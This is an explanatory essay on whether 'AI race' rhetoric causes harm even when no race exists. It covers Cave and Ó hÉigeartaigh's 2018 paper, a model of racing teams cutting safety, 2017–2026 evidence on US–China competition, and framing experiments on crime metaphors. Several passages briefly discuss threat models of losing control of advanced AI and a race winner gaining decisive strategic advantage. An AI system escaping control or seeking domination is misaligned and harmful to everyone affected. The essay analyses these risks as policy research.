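# The risks of AI race rhetoric when no race is being run

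## What is the claim that race rhetoric is dangerous without a race?

Race rhetoric is language that presents the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest with a winner. In 2017, for example, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world". *Killer Apps* (2019), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, called that view common in global capitals. Most warnings about an AI race concern the racing itself, since developers in a hurry may skip precautions. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) also claims that the rhetoric is itself dangerous, and would be even if nobody were seriously racing.

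Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both of the University of Cambridge, wrote the paper in November 2017. It runs to five pages, and it shared the best paper award at the 2018 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. It is a conceptual argument and not an empirical study, and it sorts the risks into three groups:

- risks from the rhetoric alone, whether or not anyone is racing;
- risks from a race that emerges, whether or not anyone wins it;
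- risks from somebody winning.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the rhetoric reflected real shifts in strategy, with industry research groups competing for a limited pool of talented researchers and China announcing ambitious goals for global leadership in AI. Everyone in this dispute can therefore accept that AI developers compete. They disagree about how much harm the rhetoric adds.

### Harms from the talk alone

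The paper attributes two harms to race rhetoric even when no race is under way. The first is that threats of dire loss crowd out slow, inclusive deliberation. Deciding how a society should use a powerful technology takes time. Governments have to hear from the people the technology could harm as well as from its builders, and they have to be free to conclude that some uses should wait. A minister who believes that coming second means ruin will see this process as needless delay.

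Chatham House (2023), the London foreign-policy institute, argued that calling AI a race may be an acceptable turn of phrase while officials draft a strategy, but could do damage when they come to build the structural measures that AI ethics probably requires. An aggressive, race-like posture could lead states to sidestep some ethical principles entirely, and officials may start to treat the rest as a means of getting ahead rather than as ends in themselves. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), an evaluation of ethics guidelines, contains a blunter version, in which ethical considerations come to look like "impediments" and drop out of research and development altogether. These are predictions, and confirming them would require a record of actual decisions.

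The other harm is that winner-takes-all talk can start a real race. Suppose officials in two countries hear that whoever arrives first takes everything, and each group knows the other has heard it too. Speeding up then looks prudent to both, and a race begins. Essays from Cambridge's AI & Geopolitics Project make the same point. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors warn that the framing (the choice of which features of an issue, and which responses to it, to emphasize) is powerful less because it is accurate than because it becomes self-fulfilling.

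These two harms need separate evidence because they happen under different conditions. A government can cut short its own deliberation even if the supposed rival does nothing, but race rhetoric can spark a race only if it reaches the rival and the rival responds.

### Harms that need a race

If parties do start racing, the dangers are more familiar. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that the United States and China would find it much harder to cooperate on essential safety research, secrecy would stifle public debate about the risks, and programmers might loosen the restraints on their systems. Officials might even tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable.

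The EA Forum entry *AI race* summarises a mathematical model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of why racing erodes safety. Several teams try to be the first to build AI. Each has a capability *c* and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (maximum precaution). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and the probability of disaster is 1 − *s*, using the winner's *s*. Each team values a disaster at 0, winning without a disaster at 1, and another team winning without a disaster at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams, from 0 to 1.

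Some made-up numbers show how this works. The leading team has capability 0.8 and safety 0.5, so its score is 0.3. The other team has capability 0.6. If it also keeps its safety at 0.5, it scores 0.1 and loses. The leader's AI then has an even chance of avoiding disaster, so the losing team can expect 0.5 × (1 − *e*). If the weaker team instead cuts its safety to just under 0.3, it wins, and can expect just under 0.3. Cutting safety pays once *e* is above roughly 0.4, and the probability of disaster goes from 50% to about 70%. (The leader would probably cut its own safety in reply, which this sum leaves out.)

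The weaker team can cross that line without any change in either team's technology if its dislike of losing grows slightly. This is one way rhetoric could matter, because a threat of dire loss is an attempt to raise *e*. But *e* is an input to the model, so the model cannot show whether speeches and headlines raise it.

The last group of risks concerns victory. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination, a definition quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. According to that essay, advocates of racing typically avoid the term. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority" instead. A winner with that much power would endanger everyone else even if its AI worked exactly as intended, so better safety testing would not remove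 this risk.

### What makes a contest a race

A race here means that two or more parties are each trying to reach the same goal first, and each speeds up because of the others. The American and Soviet efforts to put a person on the Moon are the standard example. An arms race is a contest for military superiority in which each side builds up because the other does. It need not have a finish line, since navies that raced to build battleships could always build another.

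A rivalry is looser than either. The parties want to outdo one another, but there may be nothing to reach first and no reason to hurry. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a blog essay on Astral Codex Ten, uses cars as its example. American and Chinese carmakers compete, but no US automobile policy aims to win a "car race" against China. A carmaker that releases a good model two years late loses sales but continues to sell cars.

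The same essay accepts that "race" fits AI on certain assumptions. One is that AI might destroy humanity unless somebody first learns to align it, that is, to make it pursue the goals its makers intend. In that case, it matters a great deal whether careful developers get there before careless ones. Another is that AI will set off runaway technological progress, turning a small lead today into an enormous one. Astral Codex Ten objects that many people repeat the phrase without considering the assumptions behind it.

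Some writers include carelessness in the definition of "racing". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes racing as involving a willingness to give up some safety for competitive advantage. That is often true of races, but it is better to leave it out of the definition. Otherwise "racing makes AI less safe" is true by definition, and nobody can test it.

### The contests inside "the AI race"

The phrase "the AI race" covers at least five contests, and they differ in how much they resemble a race.

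*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes Elon Musk saying that firms "kind of have to race" because a competitor who builds AI will otherwise crush them. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AI products show few of the network effects that would let a first mover hold on to its market. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Musk was describing a firm that does not build AI at all, and a firm may well have to keep up without having to be first.

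States compete with each other over AI, but often without a clear finish line. By April 2019, more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, according to CNAS, and China had set a goal of becoming the global leader in AI by 2030. "Leader" could mean having the best models, the most users or the strongest army, and a country might have one of these without the others.

The contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, is the AI competition that looks most like a race. Slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019) distinguish it from the "many different competitions" in AI, whose leaders differ and change. With AGI, there might not be room for many winners, and the leader's position might become unassailable. AGI was still speculative then, but according to the slides it might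 at some point seem imminent. The slides also include the statement "Beliefs matter", which bears directly on rhetoric.

Military competition over AI is a separate contest, and may be more than one. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races, some involving violent non-state groups, rather than the US–China face-off described in the press. Its reasoning was that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon.

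Economic adoption is the least like a race. A country whose hospitals and factories take up AI a year late loses roughly a year of benefits, but its neighbour's earlier start does not take away the later ones. RAND, the American research organisation, nonetheless counts adoption as one of five races in a "pentathlon", alongside the advance towards AGI, military benefit, dominance of the global AI ecosystem, and the management of large-scale AI risk. The last is awkward for critics of race rhetoric, because a government that wanted to win it would have reason to be more careful.

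Lumping these contests together makes it easy to use the stakes of one to justify policy in another. Somebody who believes that AGI could bring a decisive strategic advantage has a reason to care who builds it first. That is no reason to relax the rules on software that screens job applicants, but it can be mistaken for one if both are called part of "the AI race".

### Telling the harm of the talk from the harm of the rivalry

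We can test a claim that race rhetoric caused a harm by asking whether the harm would have occurred if the same parties had behaved the same way but nobody had called it a race. If it would have, the rhetoric is not the cause.

If a company shortens its safety testing because a competitor is about to launch a similar product, its managers would probably have made the same decision even if nobody had called the competition a race. But a legislature might drop an audit requirement after members warn that China will win, in a year when no Chinese developer has done anything new. If the requirement had enough votes before the warnings began, the rhetoric is a plausible cause of the decision.

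When the alleged harm is a new race, the test should hold fixed only what the parties did before the talk began. The talk is supposed to do its damage by changing how they behave, so their later behaviour must be allowed to vary.

Two other explanations compete with rhetoric in nearly every case. The more obvious is real competition, which can produce both the talk and the harm. If two states really are racing, their leaders will say so and their developers will cut corners, but the speeches may not be why the corners were cut. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), holds that AI is "genuinely first-past-the-post" for the United States and China. If that is right, much of the haste would occur even if nobody talked about a race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* warns that the race makes precautions and cooperation less likely "whether a mere narrative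 or a harsh reality", and also asserts that a race has long been under way in practice. Someone who holds both views cannot tell whether the narrative or the actual race did the damage.

The other explanation is interest, since a company that does not want regulation has a reason to talk about a race whether or not it believes in one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the largest technology firms push the China race narrative in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI in an essay opposing safety regulation. (The article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it does not independently support his earlier claim.) If these firms would have avoided regulation by talking about jobs or innovation instead, then their lobbying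 explains the result and the race rhetoric does not. If legislators would have resisted those arguments but gave in to this one, both explanations hold, because interest led the firms to talk about a race and the rhetoric persuaded legislators.

Real competition is harder to separate from rhetoric, because each can intensify the other. Often, rhetoric will have weakened a rule sooner, or further, than competition alone would have. How much rhetoric explains depends in large part on whether the United States and China are in fact racing, and for which of these goals.

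## Is there a race for the rhetoric to describe?

In most uses, "the AI race" means a race between the United States and China to build AGI. Whether that race exists depends on whether both sides want to build AGI first and whether each is hurrying because of the other. Plans, speeches and budgets can show what each side wants, but showing that one is hurrying because of the other requires cases in which it sped up after its rival did something. The answer differs between governments and companies, and it has shifted since 2017.

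### The argument that it began as a fiction

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and intends to use it to gain lasting dominance. He concluded that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung quote the passage in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

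The claim is narrower than the title suggests. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes another passage, in which Ó hÉigeartaigh sets out the assumptions behind the winner-takes-all scenario. They include that AI can speed up AI research and that, past some point, the leader can keep its lead indefinitely. He calls it plausible that AI will reach such a point. So someone can accept his claims about China and still believe that reaching it first would matter enormously.

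*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 essay by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the independent researcher Kristy Loke in The Wire China, argued that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and saw current methods as a promising step that would probably fall short. It added that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that there was no sign of a major investment in anything like the Manhattan Project.

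Rendall and his co-authors, writing in October 2026, were more cautious, considering it "far from clear" that the two countries are racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, "at any rate in public", as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. The words "in public" matter because a government with a secret programme might make much the same public statements.

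Rendall and his co-authors rely on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, as Transformer does, so their agreement with him is weaker evidence than the plans and budgets they cite.

### The Commission's "Manhattan Project"

The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, took the opposite view in November 2024. The top recommendation of its annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. One of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

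The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence of Helberg's statement on the day it came out and found none. He wrote in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that AGI came up only a handful of times in 793 pages, always in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it.

The report did note that the Chinese Communist Party had long wanted to lead the world in AI. Lovely replied that this is a different ambition from building AGI. The goal of leadership by 2030 comes from the State Council's 2017 plan, which set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the country's AI industry by that year. According to Lovely, this was only a little more optimistic than 2024 market forecasts. He took it as a sign of normal industrial growth, whereas some forecasters expect AGI to make whole economies grow at rates never seen before.

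He also found technical mistakes. The report refers to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3", and its definition of AGI covers both systems "as good as" humans and systems that surpass the sharpest minds at every task. These mistakes are reason to doubt the commissioners' expertise, but they aren't evidence about China either way.

Lovely argued that the Commission had asked for a crash programme without publishing any evidence that China had one. He did not rule out that China was rushing to build AGI, and the commissioners may have known more than they published. Lovely asked Helberg for comment but had received no reply when he published.

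Lovely later added a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who summarised what Steve Hsu, a commentator with a long record of talking up Chinese technology, had heard from investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. Hsu reported no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in an arms race. The people he met were quietly confident that China could catch up a few years later and make most of the money. This evidence is third-hand and anecdotal, but it describes a sensible strategy, usually called fast following. A government would hardly choose that strategy if it expected whoever built AGI first to dominate the world.

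US policy has been mixed. Under President Biden, the United States built up export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad), reportedly in part to secure a lead in AGI. The controls slowed a rival, which is compatible with racing but is not the same as speeding up. Under President Trump, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan called imminent AGI "a distraction", and the government allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions. Rendall and his co-authors take such loosening as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently either. The sales make more sense if the aim is market share. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack".

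### What Chinese plans and spending show

China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, is about using the technology. The State Council published it in August 2025. According to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Vedomosti, it calls for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Transformer reports that the initiative never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The omission matters, even though it might be expected in a plan about adoption, because Transformer describes the initiative as the country's most comprehensive blueprint for AI. A government that had staked its future on AGI would probably have mentioned it there.

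China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, does mention AGI. It commits the country to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", without setting a deadline or favouring a method. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, is also milder than the English one, since a more direct translation would be "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Still, AGI was absent from one central document and appeared in another within seven months. According to *Китай включва грамотността на учениците в областта на ИИ в оценката*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the plan emphasises a leading position in industrial applications of AI.

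Statements from late 2026 are similar. At an AI+ event in early December, China's industry ministry announced that more than 30% of large industrial enterprises were using AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* (2026). The core AI industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan, already above the 2017 plan's target for 2030. The ministry said it would focus on high-performance chips and fundamental algorithms, and encourage research on brain-inspired AI and world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings behave). Such research could one day contribute to AGI, but the ministry presented it as part of an industrial programme.

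Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool and asks how it can serve economic, political and social goals five years from now. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Officials who think of AI this way have less reason to race.

Hardware may be better evidence than documents, because moving chips is harder than writing a sentence. Building the largest models requires many advanced chips working together, and China's are spread across many firms. A state project to reach AGI by the American route would have to gather them, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. This argues against a Chinese state project but does not rule out a race by Chinese companies, since American companies pursue AGI without their government gathering chips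 for them.

American AI companies spend far more than Chinese ones. The leading American companies are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars in pursuit of AGI, according to The Wire China. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. The gap is usually illustrated by comparing Zhipu AI, one of China's best-known developers, which had raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock-market listing, with OpenAI, which had received $13 billion from Microsoft alone. That comparison is lopsided because it sets a start-up against the most famous company in the field and leaves out Chinese giants such as Alibaba.

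Chinese intentions are harder to infer from the gap. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese firms can buy, whatever the price, so some of the gap reflects what they cannot do. A company with few chips may still be trying as hard as it can. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution attributes China's turn towards efficiency, adoption and physical machines to both industry constraints and Beijing's policy focus. The figures show that China is badly placed to win a contest of scale, but not whether it would enter one if it could.

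### Signs that China has begun to race

Several Chinese companies say they want AGI. The heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have both said so, and Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report in which Alibaba's chief executive called AGI the company's primary objective. But the term does not always mean what it means in Silicon Valley. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and believes that true AGI needs a body to act in the physical world.

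The recent plans of Zhipu (also called Z.AI) are less ambiguous. According to *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a Mint report by two Wall Street Journal reporters, co-founder Tang Jie told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. He called this the "Touch High Project" and said the company would also invest in "extreme safety governance". Many Americans expect self-improving AI to set off runaway progress, so a Chinese company was pursuing the same goal on a schedule.

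In *Trump on superintelligence*, a LessWrong post surveying Chinese statements, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they believe in human-level AI but not yet in artificial superintelligence. If so, they could be pursuing AGI without expecting it to give them an unassailable lead.

The quality of Chinese models is another reason to suspect a race. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a Chinese essay on AI and global order, reports that the model came fourth among 189 in a ranking by the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3 and its Chinese rivals DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 all have open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them. Zhou concludes that the gap with the United States keeps narrowing.

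Qian disagrees, citing the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of what AI models can do, on which Chinese models have stayed months behind American ones. Her evidence is the better guide to the overall gap because Zhou relies on one summer's ranking and on coding and security tests where Chinese models did especially well. Chinese researchers also told Mint's reporters that they trail American labs by months or more.

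We can't infer from a lag of a few months whether China is racing, because a competent fast follower would also be a few months behind. The lag matters more for its effect on Americans. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead. Someone who accepts this will feel pressed by a close follower even if the follower is not racing.

The best evidence of a Chinese reaction concerns Mythos, an Anthropic system that can find security flaws automatically. Mint reports that when Anthropic released it in 2026, Beijing responded with alarm and pushed domestic companies to match it. In August, Zhipu said it had done so. Zhou reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. The Chinese state hurried its companies to match an American system, as a participant in a race would.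 But the goal was a particular cyber capability, some way short of AGI, which a government might want for defence alone. Mint also names no official who gave the order.

Chinese officials have talked more about very advanced AI since late 2025. The 2025 edition of a safety framework from China's cyberspace regulator warned that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence and compete with humanity for control. In November 2026 the Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though some readers may take the warning as the journal's own view. A few days later Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's record of their meeting gave little detail.

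Most of this talk is about losing control of superintelligence, not about building it before the Americans do. It matters here because officials could not race to build something they dismissed as science fiction, and that disbelief is weakening. The new concern is not making Beijing slow down, either. *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and in September a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed American calls for one as "fearmongering".

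Some Chinese statements also sound more like race rhetoric in English than in Chinese. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, published an article on AI. Mint reported that he called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. In World Journal's Chinese-language report on the same article, *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治*, he calls it the main battlefield of *global technology competition*. Chen did single out American companies and their models as threats, so the rivalry was plainly on his mind. But someone who read only the Mint report would think he had explicitly declared a contest between the two countries.

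Military AI is harder to judge. One of the six threats in Chen's article is a fundamental change in warfare, and his example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he said AI had moved from a supporting role to a key one. This shows that a senior Chinese official is watching foreign armies use AI, but it is little evidence of what China's own army is building. American spending is easier to trace. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI, but his company was selling AI to the Pentagon at the time. A mutual build-up is likely between two rival powers, but nothing in these figures connects it to AGI.

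### The race among American companies

The evidence for a race is much stronger among the American companies. The Wire China essay even says that the race to AGI is "being run between U.S. companies", with Chinese AGI as the justification. The essay argues that Washington should cooperate with Beijing, so this description suits its case, but other evidence also supports it.

People inside the companies also describe a race. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, reproduces his post and a reply from Evan Hubinger, who agreed that AI could kill everyone but believed that Anthropic was "trying its best". Hubinger did not deny that the company was trying to build superintelligence,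 and he said that nobody there yet had a plan for making it safe.

Executives speak openly about where AI is heading. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He added that a good outcome probably required the whole industry to depart from its "default path", so he presumably doubts that his own company can fix the problem by changing alone.

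The companies are also close together. *AI #195*, Zvi's newsletter of 19 November 2026, covered new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index and trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis's index.

The AI companies compete closely, but they also share a goal beyond the next product and are investing enormous sums to reach it, which makes this more than a rivalry. It is harder to prove from outside that each company hurries *because of* the others, and the evidence for that comes largely from insiders. But no comparable insider in the Chinese government has described a race to AGI, and no comparable spending suggests one.

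### Where "nobody is racing" holds, and until when

The public evidence from 2017, when Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their paper, to the end of 2025 fits the view that neither the American nor the Chinese government was seriously racing to build AGI. American officials sometimes acted as if they had a rival in that race, but there is little sign that Beijing was trying to build AGI first.

In 2026 it became less certain that no race was under way. If one did begin, it most likely began when Beijing pushed its companies to match Mythos, because that is a reported case of the state speeding up in response to an American system. The evidence for a race would be much stronger if the state had also gathered chips for a single project or set a date for AGI. Up to December 2026, its published plans were still mostly about factories, chips and adoption.

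Chinese companies moved sooner and further than their government. Zhipu was working towards self-improving AI by July 2026 at the latest and, if its own claim is right, had matched an American system at Beijing's urging by August. It now seems to be racing. OpenAI and Anthropic were racing in 2026 and probably had been for years. There is too little public evidence to tell whether there is a race in military AI. China and the United States have competed over economic adoption throughout, with China setting ambitious targets and the United States campaigning to sell chips and software abroad.

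These dates matter for testing the 2018 argument. Decisions that American officials made before 2026 are the place to start looking for harm from talk of a US–China race to AGI, as distinct from harm from the race itself. Those officials may have feared that China was racing to build AGI, but the public record gives little reason to think it was. Even in that period, American companies complicate the test, because they were already competing hard with each other and had their own reasons to want fewer rules.

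## Does the word "race" change what people want done?

American officials who feared a Chinese race to AGI before 2026 had little public evidence of one, but the metaphor of a race was vivid. *Who the hell is upstream pushing them all in?*, a paper on public health, explains that a metaphor describes something unfamiliar (the target domain) in terms of something familiar (the source domain). "The AI race" applies what everybody knows about running races to a technology that few people understand.

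Like all framing, a metaphor highlights some parts of a subject and leaves out others. *The landslide's conceptualizing economic decline and its framing effect* gives the example of describing the Covid-19 pandemic as a battle, which emphasizes its urgency but omits the search for its source and the period of recovery.

### What a race takes for granted

AI development only partly resembles a running race, which has a single track, a finish line and one winner, and rewards speed.

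In their Lawfare article *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the AI race has no finish line. Military AI is a continuing build-up of capabilities, each of which a rival can match in turn, unlike the space race to which the Trump administration's AI Action Plan compares it. Even AGI would be a finish line only if reaching it settled the contest. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, but most of their arms race came afterwards.

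AI competition also has no single measure of who is ahead. Customers care about cost, response time and reliability as well as raw intelligence, and Arbel and Tokson think this gives an opening to Chinese companies, which have had to learn to do more with less computing power. Yet many states have made it a policy to rise in indexes of AI "readiness", which Chatham House says can be crude. One of them, by the consultancy Oxford Insights, gave ten indicators equal weight, so having an AI strategy counted for as much as the national rate of internet use. Such indexes put countries on a single scale by leaving out the rule of law, a free press and transparent institutions, which Chatham House suggests might be better indicators of whether a country can use AI well.

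The idea of one winner is doubtful because knowledge spreads between competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had a reasoning model four months later. Companies can also train a model on the outputs of another company's model, which is known as distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson conclude that when a leader speeds up, its pursuers often speed up too.

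These cases show that a lead is hard to keep, but not that it is worthless. Distillation requires access to the model, so a company can slow it by keeping its best system private, although spies might still steal that system. Arbel and Tokson also acknowledge that the leaders in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the most advanced computer chips, have stayed ahead for decades. They treat AI differently because its ideas spread through papers, products and poached staff, whereas those technologies depend on factories and hard-won manufacturing skill. But the largest AI models run on chips made with this lithography, so part of the AI contest belongs with the exceptions.

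The emphasis on speed affects policy most directly. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has said that military AI will be a race in which "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Unlike a runner, a developer may gain by stopping, because testing can make a system more reliable. An army gains no advantage from being first to deploy a system that picks the wrong targets.

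### When the metaphor fits

The race metaphor does fit if whoever is first gains a decisive strategic advantage. Arbel and Tokson say lasting victory would involve conquering the other country, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation so credibly that it submits for good. They think politicians who want this should openly defend it as a war of domination and not call it "winning the race". But if the first country to build superintelligence could do these things, there would be a finish line and one winner, and a few months might decide which country it was.

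Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would produce such an advantage. They argue that the lead would last only if the returns were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns instead, with hardware and electricity as the eventual bottlenecks.

Some made-up numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose two countries' AI systems double in capability at the same rate, but one country starts four months after the other. If doubling takes a year, the leader's systems are always about 1.26 times as capable as the follower's. If doubling takes a month, they are always 16 times as capable. The follower is never more than four months behind, but in the fast case those four months might be enough for the leader to disable it. If growth is steady rather than exponential, the leader's relative advantage shrinks every year. (Capability is not really a single quantity that doubles, so this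 only illustrates the logic.)

Arbel and Tokson concede that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous", but they object that nobody knows how to align such a system and that hurrying to build one is "a race toward a brick wall". If they are right, being first would not make anyone the winner. So a politician who just says "race" is relying on two debatable claims without having to argue for them: that arriving first brings domination, and that the winner can control what it has built.

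### The crime experiments

Experiments can test whether audiences absorb these assumptions. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson proposed that metaphors guide how people think and act. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* illustrates their theory with talk of cancer as an enemy in a war. The best-known test of the theory concerned crime.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in a fictional city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. The students wrote what the city should do, and two coders sorted their answers into enforcement (more police, harsher sentences) and social reform (better schools, less poverty). Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed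 enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

The difference remained when only one word varied between the two reports. Among 253 American adults recruited online, 71% of the "beast" group and 54% of the "virus" group favoured enforcement. The difference disappeared when the word was not used to describe crime, and participants instead thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a report without the metaphor.

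Two further experiments asked people which issue they would investigate before advising the city. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of the "beast" group chose policing or prisons, compared with 22% of the "virus" group, but when it came in the last sentence, it made no significant difference. Thibodeau and Boroditsky inferred that people use a metaphor to interpret what they read next. If that applies to AI, an official who first reads about a "race" might ask for a briefing on Chinese models before one on accidents.

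Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most named the statistics. A follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), found that the metaphor still affected people's choices when they chose from a list of policies instead of thinking up their own.

### A failed replication and a reply

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the version with a list of policies and did not find the effect. They added a group who read that crime was a "problem", to compare each metaphor with plainer wording. They also wrote a version of the report without other phrases, such as "defense systems", that might reinforce the beast or virus metaphor. They ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States. The first three,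 with about 250 participants each, were too small to detect a small effect, so the fourth had 1,026.

Participants in the fourth experiment scored 0 if their two favourite policies were both reforms and 2 if both were enforcement. The averages were practically the same, at 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem".

Reading about crime did change people's minds, whichever word the text used. The average score rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 afterwards in the Dutch experiment, and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. Similarly, an article about China's latest AI model might make readers want to go faster whether or not it contains the word "race". If so, dropping the word would achieve little.

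Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that the replication had misclassified one of the five policies, neighbourhood watch programmes. Americans had rated these as slightly closer to enforcement in 2011, but as closer to reform by 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined data from Steen's largest experiment with a new sample, 876 people in total, and counted neighbourhood watch as reform. They found that 34.0% of the "beast" group chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of the "virus" group.

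This correction is reasonable, but it came after the replication had failed, and the result depends on it. With the old classification, the combined data pointed towards the virus metaphor making people *more* keen on enforcement. A better test in the same paper left out the disputed policy and had 521 people choose between more street patrols and better education. In the "beast" group 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the "virus" group, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.039).

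The gap of under 8 points was less than half the gap in the original experiment. In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky stressed that a metaphor could divide people more than party politics did. But in the 2015 test, 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the metaphors.

The two teams' results are compatible with a small effect that appears in some versions of the task and not in others. Steen and colleagues never retested the 2011 version in which students had to think of a solution themselves, so the effect may be larger in that kind of task. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) maintain in *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of the wider research, that the choice of frame matters. Thibodeau co-wrote the review, so it is not an independent assessment of the crime studies.

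### "War" and "race" on climate change

In *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017) tested the word "race" in an experiment. People read a short article that described American efforts to cut emissions as a war, a race or an issue. According to The Conversation, 3,000 Americans took part online, and the wording varied throughout the article, so the country would "combat" excessive energy use in one version and "go after" it in another.

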